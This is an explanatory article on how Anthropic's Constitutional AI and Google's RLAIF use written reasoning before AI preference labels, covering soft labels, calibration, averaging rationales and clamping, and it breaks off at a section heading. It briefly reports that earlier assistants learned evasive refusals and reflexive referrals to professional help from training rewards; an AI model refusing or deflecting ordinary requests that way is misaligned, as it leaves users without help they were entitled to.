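# Chain-of-thought reasoning before AI preference labels in Constitutional AI and RLAIF

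## How a model labels preferences, and where reasoning enters

Developers train a language model to be an assistant partly by comparing its responses. The model writes two responses to the same prompt, a judge picks the better one, and training makes similar responses more likely. Each recorded choice is called a preference label. At first, people supplied the labels, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Since 2022, developers have also used a language model, the labeler, to supply some or all of them, in a variant called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The labeler can answer immediately or write out its reasoning first. Anthropic and Google have both tested whether the written reasoning improves the labels, with mixed results.

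Comparisons have a practical advantage over scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on human choices between video clips of one to two seconds. Contractors needed three to five seconds per choice, and in some domains people found comparing easier than scoring. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied the same method to chat at Anthropic, where crowdworkers talked with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. Such labels are noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, so a "correct" label is often just the one that a particular group of people gave.

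### One comparison, step by step

Suppose a user's flatmate keeps eating her yoghurt, and she asks an assistant how to get even. Response A suggests writing her name on the pots and talking frankly to the flatmate. Response B suggests stirring hot sauce into the next pot and leaving it for the flatmate. B is more harmful, though some people wouldn't mind it.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave their labeler each comparison as a multiple-choice question. The prompt begins with a few solved examples, followed by the conversation, a principle (a short written rule for choosing), and the two responses, labeled (A) and (B). It ends with the words "The answer is:". The team wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.

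At the end of the prompt the labeler computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The training code needs only two of these, for (A) and for (B), and reads them as logarithms. Say the log-probabilities are −0.6 and −2.0. As ordinary probabilities they are 0.549 and 0.135, and the remaining 0.316 belongs to tokens that are no answer at all. Dividing by the sum of the two removes that remainder:

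p = 0.549 / (0.549 + 0.135) = 0.80

This 0.80 is a soft label, the probability that A is the better response. Rounding it to 1 gives a hard label, which records that A is preferred but not how probable that is. Anthropic's earlier work used hard labels from humans. Crowdworkers could mark how strongly they preferred a response, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight. For AI labels produced without written reasoning, Bai and colleagues report much better results from soft labels than from hard ones.

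### From the label to the trained assistant

The label next serves to train a preference model. This model reads a conversation with a single response and returns a score. One score means little by itself; the gap between two scores carries the information. If d is the score of A minus the score of B, the logistic function

s(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

converts the gap into a predicted probability that A is better. A gap of zero gives 0.5. Statisticians know this as the Bradley-Terry model, and Christiano and colleagues compare it to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins. Training adjusts the preference model to lower the following loss, with p the soft label:

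L = −[p log s(d) + (1 − p) log(1 − s(d))]

The 2017 paper used a loss of this form, with p = 0.5 for clips that a person judged equally good. This loss is still common. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) presents it as part of the standard framework. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) replaces the score gap with a more general measure of preference but keeps the same cross-entropy and treats the hard label as the case p = 1.

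The slope of the loss with respect to d is s(d) − p. Training therefore widens the gap as long as the predicted probability is below the label, and narrows it once the prediction overshoots. For the yoghurt comparison the loss is lowest at d = log(0.80/0.20), about 1.39. With a hard label of 1 there is no lowest point, and a wider gap always lowers the loss a little more:

| Score gap d | Predicted probability s(d) | Loss with soft label 0.8 | Loss with hard label 1 |
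|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.01 |

A real preference model fits many thousands of comparisons with one set of weights, so no pair's scores settle exactly where that pair's loss is lowest. Labels close to 0 or 1 still push the two scores apart.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The assistant in training, called the policy, writes responses to many prompts. The preference model scores each response, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. In the yoghurt case, the policy would become more likely to suggest frank words and less likely to suggest hot sauce. Bai and colleagues, in the human-feedback paper, used the score as the reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They set the penalty so low that they thought it might be unnecessary. Wide score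 gaps therefore become large differences in reward. Neither the labeler nor anything it wrote is used at this stage. Its only contribution to the policy's training is the number p for each pair.

### Calibration

The loss uses the value of p, so the probability has to be right as well as the choice. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, call predictions calibrated when the probability assigned to an outcome matches how often the outcome occurs. Among comparisons with a label of 0.8 for the first response, that response should be better in 80%.

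If two labelers each pick the better response in 80 of 100 comparisons, but one assigns 0.80 to every choice and the other 0.99, their hard labels are equally accurate. As soft labels, the 0.80s are calibrated, while the 0.99s are overconfident by 0.19. Expected calibration error, a common summary measure, averages such differences between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions. Overconfident labels push the preference model toward a much larger score gap between the two responses. Its loss is lowest at a gap of 1.39 for a label of 0.80 and about 4.6 for a label of 0.99, although both labelers are right equally often. Calibration alone doesn't make labels useful. If the better response comes first half the time, a labeler that always gives 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but never indicates which response is better.

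Kadavath and colleagues tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. Their largest models were well calibrated when the prompt listed lettered options and the model answered with a letter. Calibration also improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt. The Constitutional AI team cites this result as its reason to expect well-calibrated soft labels. The inference is reasonable, but exam-style questions mostly have accepted answers, whereas the right answer about the hot sauce depends on who judges. The same study found that models look miscalibrated after RLHF until researchers adjust their temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens all the probabilities together.

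### Anthropic's pipeline and Google's

Constitutional AI has two stages: critique and revision, then comparisons. In the first stage, a helpful assistant with no training in harmlessness responds to prompts designed to elicit harmful behavior. It then critiques and rewrites its response four times per prompt, each time using a principle from a set called the "constitution". Anthropic fine-tunes a pretrained model on the rewritten responses, mixed with ordinary helpful ones. The fine-tuned model generates the response pairs for the labeler and is also the starting point for the policy.

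The resulting preference model learned harmlessness from 182,831 AI labels and helpfulness from 135,296 human labels, so AI feedback was only part of what shaped the policy.

Google's version has no critique stage, and a model supplies all the preference labels. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used an off-the-shelf PaLM 2 model to label preferences for three tasks: summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They also trained policies on human labels to compare the two sources directly, which they note Anthropic had not done. They compared eleven labeling prompts by how well the resulting AI labels matched existing human labels.

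Google's prompt opens with a description of the task in place of Anthropic's randomly drawn principle, and the answer tokens are "1" and "2". Google runs each pair through the labeler twice, once in each order, because models tend to favor a position regardless of content. If response A gets 0.85 when it comes first and 0.75 when it comes second, its label is the average, 0.80. The preference model, which Google calls the reward model, then trains on these soft labels with a cross-entropy loss, as above.

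### Answering before or after a rationale

A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and a rationale is the chain of thought for one comparison. Both companies tried the answer token in two positions, directly after the question and after a rationale.

Write x for everything in the prompt: the conversation, the instructions and the two responses. A direct label is the probability of (A) given x. For a reasoned label, the labeler first generates a rationale r, and the training code then reads the probability of (A) given x and r together. The labeler computes its answer from the whole text so far, its own rationale included, so the answer is conditional on that rationale. One rationale for the yoghurt pair might observe that the flatmate could have an allergy, and conclude that (A) is better. Another, from the same labeler on the same prompt, might treat the sauce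 as a joke between friends and conclude in favor of (B). The probability of (A) after the first text can be close to 1 and after the second close to 0. Averaging over all the rationales the labeler might write gives

P(A | x) = Σ P(r | x) · P(A | x, r)

where the sum runs over the possible rationales. A single rationale supplies just one of these terms, and its probability says little about how the other rationales would have come out.

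Anthropic prompted the model to reason with the phrase "Let's think step-by-step" and put hand-written examples of reasoning at the start of the prompt. It used a pretrained model for direct labels but a helpful RLHF model for reasoned labels, because the RLHF model typically wrote better rationales. A difference between the two sets of labels could therefore come from the reasoning or from the change of model. The RLHF model usually named the preferred option in its rationale, which pushed the probabilities towards 0 or 1, so Anthropic clamped the probabilities of the reasoned labels to a fixed range.

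Google called the same labeler twice. The first call ends with a request to explain which response is better. The second call contains the original prompt, the explanation from the first call and the usual closing words. The code then reads the labeler's probabilities for "1" and "2".

### Why reasoning looked promising in 2022

The idea came from work on arithmetic and code. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before the final answer. This greatly improved performance on tasks that models struggled to do in one pass, such as long addition and running computer programs. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the scratchpad as a working memory, since later steps can reuse results stored by earlier ones.

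Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect without any training. They put eight worked solutions in the prompt, and the largest models more than doubled their scores on a set of math word problems. The gains appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters, and they were very small or negative on single-step problems. In one control, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, to give it extra computation without reasoning. In another, it wrote the reasoning after the answer. Both scored about the same as no reasoning. For labeling, this means an explanation can affect the choice only if it comes first.

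Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed even the worked solutions. Adding "Let's think step by step", the phrase Anthropic borrowed, raised one model's accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%. Results on commonsense questions were mixed. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. On StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that need several facts, it rose from 12.7% to 54.8% with one wording of the final request for an answer but fell from 54.3% to 52.3% with another. Much of the apparent gain with the first wording came from its weak baseline.

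Choosing between a frank word and hot sauce looks more like a commonsense question than long addition, because it takes few steps and a lot of background knowledge about people. The arithmetic results were therefore a weak guide to how reasoning would affect preference labels. Anthropic's largest models, at 52 billion parameters, were also smaller than those in which Wei and colleagues had seen gains. Bai and colleagues wanted rationales both to improve accuracy and to make the labeler's decisions understandable to people. Readers can check whether a rationale gives a sensible reason for the choice, but Wei and colleagues acknowledged that it was an open question how far such text accounts for the computation behind an answer.

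## Anthropic's test of whether reasoning improves judgments of harm

An AI label is useful only if the labeler can tell the better response from the worse one. In the Constitutional AI paper, Bai and colleagues tested this ability before any training on AI labels. They gave language models of several sizes 438 comparisons with known answers and had them choose with and without written reasoning. The larger models chose correctly more often when they reasoned first.

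### The 438 comparisons

Anthropic's researchers had written 221 of the comparisons in 2021. Each is a conversation between a person and an AI assistant that ends in two possible responses, which the researchers ranked by helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. By late 2022 models picked the better response well over 90% of the time. At that level the test hardly distinguishes a good labeler from a very good one, because a model at 93% gets only about 15 of the 221 comparisons wrong.

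For the new paper, the team wrote 217 harder comparisons, most of them about subtle kinds of harm. In some, the wrong choice is an evasive response. Telling the user with the missing yoghurt "I can't answer that" would harm nobody, but it wouldn't help her either, so it is a worse response than advising her to write her name on the pots. Anthropic had reason to include such cases because its crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and its earlier assistants had learned to give them. The company wanted the next assistant to engage with the request and explain any refusal.

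### Four ways to choose

As a benchmark, Bai and colleagues used preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. A preference model counts as correct when it scores the better response higher.

The language models instead saw both responses together, as options (A) and (B) of a multiple-choice question. They answered it in three ways:

- directly, with no reasoning;
- after writing one rationale;
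- after writing five separate rationales, with the probabilities of (A) and (B) averaged over the five.

Random guessing would be right half the time under any of these methods.

Accuracy rose with model size. Reasoning improved it "significantly for larger models", and averaging five rationales added what the team calls a further small boost. Preference models trained on human feedback were still more accurate, but Bai and colleagues took the trend to suggest that language models larger than 52 billion parameters, the size of their largest, would be competitive with them. The paper gives the accuracies only in a chart. Bakshi (2024), in a blog post on the paper titled *Paper Summary*, reads the chart as showing that a pretrained model of about 50 billion parameters comes close to the preference model, especially with reasoning.

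The gain is a little surprising, since Anthropic's largest model was only about half the size at which Wei and colleagues had seen reasoning help with arithmetic. Judging a response may require less skill at multi-step reasoning than solving a math problem, so a smaller model could write a useful rationale. Part of the gain may also have come from something other than the rationale.

### Did the same model answer both ways?

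To produce its training labels, Anthropic had a pretrained model answer directly and a helpful RLHF model write the rationales. If this test used the same split, the gain reflects both the change of model and the added reasoning. The helpful RLHF model had already learned from human judgments of which responses are more helpful, and some of the 438 comparisons depend on helpfulness, so it might have done better than the pretrained model even without reasoning.

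Neither the chart's caption nor the main text specifies which model wrote the rationales. The caption mentions only pretrained language models, while in the main text Bai and colleagues write that a pretrained model or a helpful RLHF policy answered the multiple-choice questions. A cleaner design would have each model answer every question both directly and with reasoning. The difference between one model's direct and reasoned answers would then measure the effect of reasoning, and the difference between the two models' direct answers would measure the effect of RLHF.

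The examples in the prompt could also have affected the result. In Anthropic's prompts for training labels, only the solved examples for reasoned labels contained hand-written rationales. An example that ends in "(A)" shows only which response the researchers preferred. Adding a rationale also shows why, for instance that a polite refusal with an explanation is better than a curt one. If the test used similar prompts, some of the gain may come from this fuller account of the researchers' standard. That would still be a good reason to include rationales in the examples, but it would not show that reasoning through the new case improves the model's judgment.

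### What averaging five rationales does

Five rationales give an estimate of the average over all the rationales the model might have written:

P(A | x) ≈ (1/5) · [P(A | x, r₁) + … + P(A | x, r₅)]

Suppose four rationales for the yoghurt pair leave the probability of A at 0.98 and the fifth leaves it at 0.05. The average is (4 × 0.98 + 0.05) / 5, or about 0.79. A labeler with only one rationale would have given either 0.98 or 0.05, depending on which rationale it happened to sample.

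For accuracy, all that matters is which response ends up above 0.5. When every rationale pushes the probability close to 0 or 1, the average favors whichever response most of the five rationales chose. Let q be the chance that one rationale leads to the correct choice on a given comparison, and treat the five as independent. The chance that at least three of them are correct is

q⁵ + 5q⁴(1 − q) + 10q³(1 − q)²

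At q = 0.7 this is 0.84, so averaging helps. At q = 0.4 it is 0.32, so averaging makes the choice worse, because it reinforces the answer the model already tends to give. Averaging has no effect at q = 0 or 1.

One plausible reason for a small boost is that averaging over several rationales helps only on comparisons where the rationales can disagree. Imagine 100 comparisons, of which the model always gets 70 right and always gets 10 wrong, while on the other 20 each rationale is correct 70% of the time. One rationale per comparison yields 84 correct choices on average, and five yield about 87. Averaging can't correct a mistake that the model makes in every rationale, such as a consistent preference for longer or more apologetic responses.

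Averaging also takes a lot of compute. Five rationales for each AI-labeled comparison in Anthropic's training set would have meant generating about 914,000 rationales, and the company clamped the reasoned labels instead. Lee and colleagues at Google later got the opposite result when they combined several rationales, so the small boost does not hold in every setting.

### How much 438 items can show

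An accuracy a measured on n items has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n), which is 1.9 percentage points for 80% accuracy on 438 items. The model could easily have scored two points higher or lower on another 438 comparisons of the same kind.

The uncertainty in the gain from reasoning can be smaller than this, because both conditions use the same items. Comparisons that the model gets right both ways, or wrong both ways, drop out. What counts is how many errors the reasoning corrects and how many new ones it introduces. In the following made-up cases, reasoning always produces 13 more correct answers out of 438, a gain of 3.0 points:

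| Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Gain in points | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 33 | 20 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 63 | 50 | 3.0 | 2.4 |

In the first case the gain is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In the last case the gain is barely larger than its standard error and could easily be due to chance. Bai and colleagues report neither the two counts nor a statistical test in the text, so "significantly" probably means that the difference looked large in the chart. A steady gain across several of the larger models would be better evidence than a gain in one, but all the models answered the same questions, so any quirk in the question set would affect all their results.

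The evidence for the small boost from five rationales is weaker. One percentage point is about four of the 438 comparisons. In the example with 20% undecided items, sampling new single rationales for the same questions would typically move the score by about one point. A small boost in one run could therefore be luck, unless it recurs across model sizes or repeated runs.

Accuracy on the full test set may understate how much reasoning helps in difficult cases. The best models had little left to gain on the older 221 items, so most of any improvement probably came from the newer, harder 217. Thirteen extra correct answers on the newer items would raise accuracy by 6 percentage points on those items, but by only 3 points on the full set.

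### Whose answers counted as correct

Anthropic's researchers wrote the comparisons and decided the answers, so the test measures how well a model reproduces their judgment. That is a sensible standard for a company that wants an assistant to follow principles written by the same people. The results are weaker support for Bai and colleagues' broader claim that large language models may be approaching crowdworkers in identifying harmful behavior. This part of the paper compares the language models with preference models trained on crowdworkers' labels, rather than with crowdworkers answering the 438 questions.

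A preference model only approximates the judgment of the people who labeled its training data. It can be better than any one of them, because individual quirks partly cancel out over several hundred thousand labels, but it also learns the preferences they share. Bai and colleagues suspect that their preference models for helpfulness and harmlessness rewarded evasiveness, because the crowdworkers had been asked only about harm and often favored evasive answers. This would put the models at a disadvantage on some of the new comparisons, which count the evasive response as wrong.

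On those items, a preference model could lose points by applying the crowdworkers' old standard. A language model without that training, or with a prompt explaining the new standard, would not lose points this way. The narrow gap between the two may therefore reflect a change in what Anthropic wanted as well as the language models' ability to judge. A separate score for the comparisons with evasive responses would show how much this change mattered. It affects the comparison with human-trained preference models much more than the comparison between direct and reasoned answers, which are both scored against the same answer key.

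### Recognizing harm in a single conversation

In an appendix, Bai and colleagues report a second test, based on conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke various language models into harmful behavior (red teaming). The crowdworkers had then rated how harmful each conversation was. The team kept conversations to which both the crowdworker and an independent reviewer had given the lowest or highest possible score. They then asked models to decide whether the assistant had behaved harmfully or ethically in a balanced set of 254 of these conversations.

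The user's messages were usually quite harmful, since the user was trying to provoke the assistant. Bai and colleagues think this may have made the task harder for small models and for models without solved examples. A model that reacts to offensive language anywhere in the conversation would label the assistant harmful even if it had politely refused. Reasoning first might help the model separate what the user asked from what the assistant did, though the experiment does not isolate that effect.

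Here the team credits reasoning and solved examples together for the improvement over a model that got neither, so the reader can't tell how much each contributed. The result is cleaner than the one on the 438 comparisons in that a switch to an RLHF model should not explain the gain. According to the caption, the models had no task-specific training and no human feedback.

The outside ratings are another strength, but keeping only conversations with extreme scores makes the task easier. It removes those on which people were unsure or disagreed, where careful reasoning might matter most. The set is also small, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points at 80% accuracy. Finally, the task is to judge a single conversation, whereas a preference label requires a choice between two responses, which may both be harmless or both be somewhat harmful.

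Anthropic used another 287 examples to test whether models could pick the type of harm from the nine labels that crowdworkers had used most often. Random guessing would be right about 11% of the time. Bai and colleagues present the results as a sign that more capable models will get better at identifying harm, but they make no claim about reasoning on this task.

### From test accuracy to training labels

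The pairs that Anthropic labeled for training differed from the test pairs. A researcher who writes a test comparison usually has a particular difference in mind, whereas both responses in a training pair came from the model already fine-tuned on revised answers. Two samples from that model can be nearly equivalent, such as two refusals that differ only in tone. The choice between them may then depend on which principle the labeler received. A principle that warns against preachy responses may favor a different refusal than one that asks for the most ethical response. If reasoning improves results on the 438 test comparisons, it probably improves the training labels too, but the test does not measure that.

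Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident each label is, although a confident wrong label does more damage in training than an uncertain one. Reasoning could therefore produce more correct choices but worse soft labels, if the remaining errors had probabilities near 0 or 1. Anthropic's reasoned labels were typically that extreme before clamping.

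## Anthropic's reasoned labels and the clamping of their probabilities

When Anthropic's labeler reasoned before choosing a response, its probabilities were very close to 0 or 1. Anthropic therefore clamped them, moving every label into the range from 0.4 to 0.6, and found that the trained assistant behaved better. After clamping, the rationale still determines which response is preferred, but almost every preference has the same strength.

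### How Anthropic made a reasoned label

The procedure starts with a red-team prompt, a message or partial conversation meant to provoke a harmful response. Bai and colleagues used 42,496 prompts written by people and 140,335 generated by a pretrained model. Each of the 182,831 prompts produced one labeled comparison between two responses. The model that writes these responses is also the starting point for the policy, so the preference model trains on responses much like those it will first score. The team suspected this similarity would improve the results.

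Next, the code drew one of the 16 principles at random. Many of them overlap, with different emphases. One is for choosing the more "age-appropriate" and "family-friendly" response, another is for choosing the one that sounds most like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi, and several include warnings against sounding preachy or accusatory. Bai and colleagues observed that varying the principle made the preference model notably more robust than using one principle for every label.

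The prompt for reasoned labels is formatted as a dialogue, which suits an RLHF model better than the plain format used for direct labels. The human's turn contains the conversation, the principle and the two responses. The assistant's turn opens with "Let's think step-by-step", and the labeler writes its rationale from there. The code then normalizes the probabilities of (A) and (B) as it does for direct labels.

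Six solved examples with hand-written rationales come before the question. In one, a parent asks how to talk to a daughter who is hiding in her room after a fight at school. According to the rationale, the first response is worse because it doesn't address the parent's question. The second response asks how old the daughter is, and the rationale ends with "Therefore, option (B) is the best response."

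The code also inserts a random principle into each example, but the rationale stays the same whichever principle is chosen, so it can't be tailored to that principle. The rationales are based on a general standard of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and a labeler that imitates them may rely less on the principle it is given.

### Why the probabilities end near 0 or 1

In all six rationales, one response is chosen as better, even when the two are close. In one example, the responses are two outlines for an essay on the fall of the Roman Empire. According to the rationale, they are roughly comparable in quality, but (B) is better because it follows the user's formatting instructions. In another, the rationale is that both responses are bad, but one is better because it at least mentions that the conduct in question is illegal. Someone who reasoned this way might be 60% or 70% sure, but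 once the text contains a choice, that option is by far the most likely answer to come next.

Suppose the direct label for the yoghurt pair is 0.80. After a rationale that ends in favor of (A), the probability may rise to 0.99, but most of that rise comes from the model reliably repeating a choice it has just written down. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they could not get soft labels without sampling several rationales per comparison. A later section covers this option and other ways to keep the uncertainty.

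Bai and colleagues attribute the extreme probabilities to the rationales, which is plausible because the choices are stated so plainly in the examples. The switch to an RLHF model for the reasoned labels may also have contributed, since Kadavath and colleagues found that such models are miscalibrated. Having the same RLHF model also answer directly, without a rationale, would show how much of the extra confidence came from its training and how much from the rationales.

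### Soft, hard and clamped labels

For direct labels, soft labels worked much better than hard ones, and Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the soft labels were fairly well calibrated. A chart of the labeler's probabilities on the test comparisons supports this, although the training pairs were probably less clear-cut.

Reasoned labels were almost hard already, so the team tried clamping them. Clamping to the range from 0.4 to 0.6 replaces a label p with

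min(max(p, 0.4), 0.6)

Clamping changes a label of 0.99 to 0.6 and a label of 0.02 to 0.4, and leaves 0.55 unchanged. It never changes which response is favored, so if the labeler leans toward option (B) regardless of content, for instance because (B) wins in four of the six solved examples, clamping does not remove that bias.

Clamping the probabilities to 20–80% improved results slightly, and clamping them to 40–60% improved results further, so Anthropic used the narrower range for its main results. Without clamping, the policies learned to give more extreme responses.

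These are all qualitative judgments. Bai and colleagues list the choice of labels among strategies that "*qualitatively* seemed to lead to more diverse and higher quality responses", and they publish no scores for the different kinds of label. They also don't define "extreme", but they may have had in mind a problem that Bai and colleagues describe in Anthropic's earlier human-feedback paper, where policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

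The reported trend favors narrower ranges, but it has to reverse at some point, because if every label were 0.5, the harmlessness data would contain no information about which response is better. The best range could be somewhat narrower or wider than 40–60%, and the paper reports no other ranges that would help locate it. The paper also doesn't report clamping the direct labels. If that had improved the assistant too, the benefit of clamping would not depend on the labels being overconfident.

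### The best score gap for each label

The effect of clamping on the preference model follows from the slope of the loss, s(d) − p. Setting the slope to zero gives the best score gap for any label:

d = log(p / (1 − p))

For a label of 0.6 the best gap is 0.41, far below the 1.39 for 0.8 and the 4.60 for 0.99. In the table, training widens the gap where the slope is negative and narrows it where the slope is positive:

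| Score gap d | Slope, label 0.6 | Slope, label 0.8 | Slope, label 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.49 |
| 0.41 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.39 |
| 1.39 | +0.20 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 3 | +0.35 | +0.15 | −0.04 |
| 4.60 | +0.39 | +0.19 | 0 |

With a label of 0.6, training widens the gap between the two scores until it reaches 0.41 and narrows any larger gap. Training with a label of 0.99 would still widen a gap of 1.39.

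*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats runaway confidence as a common failure of models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, and adds a term to the loss to keep the optimal score gap finite. Anthropic's clamp also keeps the gap finite, but by changing the labels rather than the loss.

### From the score gap to the policy

Reinforcement learning uses the score directly as the reward, so any change in the gaps between scores also changes the gaps between rewards. The human-feedback paper acknowledges that there is "no good reason" for this choice apart from precedent and simplicity.

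With r for the reward and the penalty for moving away from the starting policy written out, the usual objective is:

maximize E[r] − β · KL

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and β sets the weight of the penalty. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) gives the known solution, in which the reward for a response y is

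r(y) = β · log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + constant

Here π is the trained policy, π₀ is the starting policy, and the constant is the same for all responses to a prompt. Subtracting the equation for B from the equation for A removes the constant. With d = r(A) − r(B), the result is

π(A) / π(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] · e^(d/β)

Training thus multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(d/β). If β is 1 and the gap best fits its label, this factor is p / (1 − p). The table below also converts the gap to Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, at the human-feedback paper's rate of about 174 Elo per point of score. The last column assumes that A and B were equally likely before training and counts only those two responses.

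| Label | Best score gap | Gap in Elo points | Odds multiply by | A's share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 71 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 241 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 800 | 99 | 99% |

In this idealized case, the policy writes each response with about the probability the label assigns it. A clamped label makes the frank-words response 1.5 times as likely as the hot-sauce response, while an unclamped label makes the hot-sauce response very rare.

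Anthropic's actual penalty was much weaker. The human-feedback paper set β to 0.001, and the Constitutional AI runs reused its reinforcement learning settings. With that weight, even a label of 0.6 would multiply the odds by 1.5 to the power of 1,000, or about 10^176. Training ends long before the policy approaches such odds, so the formula can't predict how often the real assistant would suggest the sauce.

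The penalty is so small that shrinking all rewards equally should make little difference to the policy that training aims for. Dividing every score by ten, for example, would have the same effect on that policy as raising β from 0.001 to 0.01, which is still a weak penalty. Clamping is therefore more likely to have helped because it shrinks some rewards more than others.

### Clamping as label smoothing

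For labels near 0 or 1, clamping is almost identical to label smoothing, a standard way to make a classifier less confident. Smoothing mixes each label with a uniform distribution over the possible answers. In the usual formula, as given by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling*, a probability μ becomes μ(1 − α) + α/k, where k is the number of categories and α is the amount of smoothing. With two responses to choose from, a label p becomes

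(1 − α)p + α/2

Setting α to 0.8 turns a label of 1 into 0.6 and a label of 0 into 0.4, just as Anthropic's clamp does. An α of 0.4 gives the 20–80% range.

Anthropic's clamp smooths the labels heavily, removing most of the difference between the two responses' probabilities. Li and colleagues, who model how a whole group of people would rate a response, lower a probability of 1 only to 0.999 in their example, to leave a little room for variation in people's preferences. They give the remaining 0.001 to the next most likely category and argue that the usual smoothing formula can make labels less accurate.

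Smoothing and clamping treat labels in the middle of the range differently. Clamping leaves 0.55 unchanged, while smoothing with α = 0.8 moves it to 0.51. This difference hardly matters for Anthropic's reasoned labels, because the probability is rarely near the middle after a rationale.

The comparison also shows how clamping changes the training signal. The loss is linear in the label, and 0.6 = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5. Writing L(p) for the loss with label p,

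L(0.6) = 0.2 · L(1) + 0.8 · L(0.5)

Training on a label of 0.6 is therefore the same as giving a hard label one-fifth of its normal weight and adding four-fifths of the loss for a tie. The hard-label term widens the score gap, while the tie term pulls the scores together because it is lowest when they are equal.

### Why clamping does not restore calibration

If a labeler is right in 80% of comparisons, an unclamped label of 0.99 overstates its accuracy by 0.19, and a label clamped to 0.6 understates it by 0.20. By this measure, clamping to 40–60% replaces overconfidence with about as much underconfidence. Clamping to 20–80% would make the labels calibrated, but Anthropic got better results with the 40–60% range.

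This could be consistent with calibration, because the labeler may have been right closer to 60% of the time on the training pairs. Both responses in a pair came from the same model and were sometimes nearly equivalent. People also disagree about such choices, and Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time. But Bai and colleagues report no accuracy for the training pairs, and they chose the range based on how the assistants behaved. Their result supports limiting the labels but doesn't show that 0.6 is the right probability.

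Even if 0.6 were right on average, it would be wrong for many individual pairs. Perhaps 95% of people would prefer the frank talk to the hot sauce, while they might split evenly between two refusals that differ only in tone. After clamping, the preferred response in each pair gets a label of 0.6.

*Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) distinguishes two sources of such uncertainty. One is noise, where a label has been flipped to the wrong response, which researchers typically handle by smoothing labels or excluding data. The other is variation in people's judgments, which makes the preference itself uncertain. A labeler that mistakenly picks the hot sauce has added noise, but there may be no correct choice between the two refusals, and it's impossible to tell from a single clamped value which kind of uncertainty is present.

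Clamping also removes nearly all differences in confidence, since labels of 0.70, 0.95 and 0.999 all become 0.6. This would be a serious loss for direct labels, which were reasonably well calibrated. It probably matters little for reasoned labels, because the difference between 0.97 and 0.999 may depend more on how bluntly the preference is worded in the rationale than on how much better the preferred response is.

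### What the preference model learns from many labels

Hard labels don't always produce an overconfident preference model. In Anthropic's human-feedback paper, the human labels were hard, yet the preference models trained only on helpfulness were very well calibrated. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident.

Disagreement among crowdworkers probably explains this. When similar pairs have conflicting labels, the preference model learns something close to their average. Anthropic also trained the model on the data only once to limit overfitting, so it had little opportunity to memorize individual labels.

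A single AI labeler is likely to be more consistent than a group of human labelers, including in its mistakes. If it favors responses that explicitly condemn wrongdoing, it may choose the one that does in nearly every pair where the other doesn't. Choosing the principle at random restores some disagreement between labels, which may be one reason this method made the preference model more robust.

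Let q be the share of similar pairs in which the labeler favors a certain kind of response, and assume that its unclamped labels are exactly 0 or 1. Those labels average q. The clamped labels average 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.2q. If the preference model learns these averages, the score gaps are:

| Share of similar pairs in which the labeler favors one kind of response | Score gap, unclamped | Score gap, clamped to 40–60% |
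|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.24 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.40 |

More consistent preferences still produce larger gaps, so the preference model can recover some of the differences in confidence that individual clamped labels lack. But clamping shrinks larger gaps by a larger factor, about five when 60% of labels favor one response and more than eleven when 99% do.

This could explain the extreme responses. With unclamped labels, a trait that the labeler almost always favors gets a very large reward, so reinforcement learning may add more of it even where it makes the response less useful or less pleasant. Clamping reduces the reward for such traits the most. Bai and colleagues don't propose this mechanism, and testing it would require comparing the score gaps of preference models trained with and without clamping.

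### Harmlessness against helpfulness

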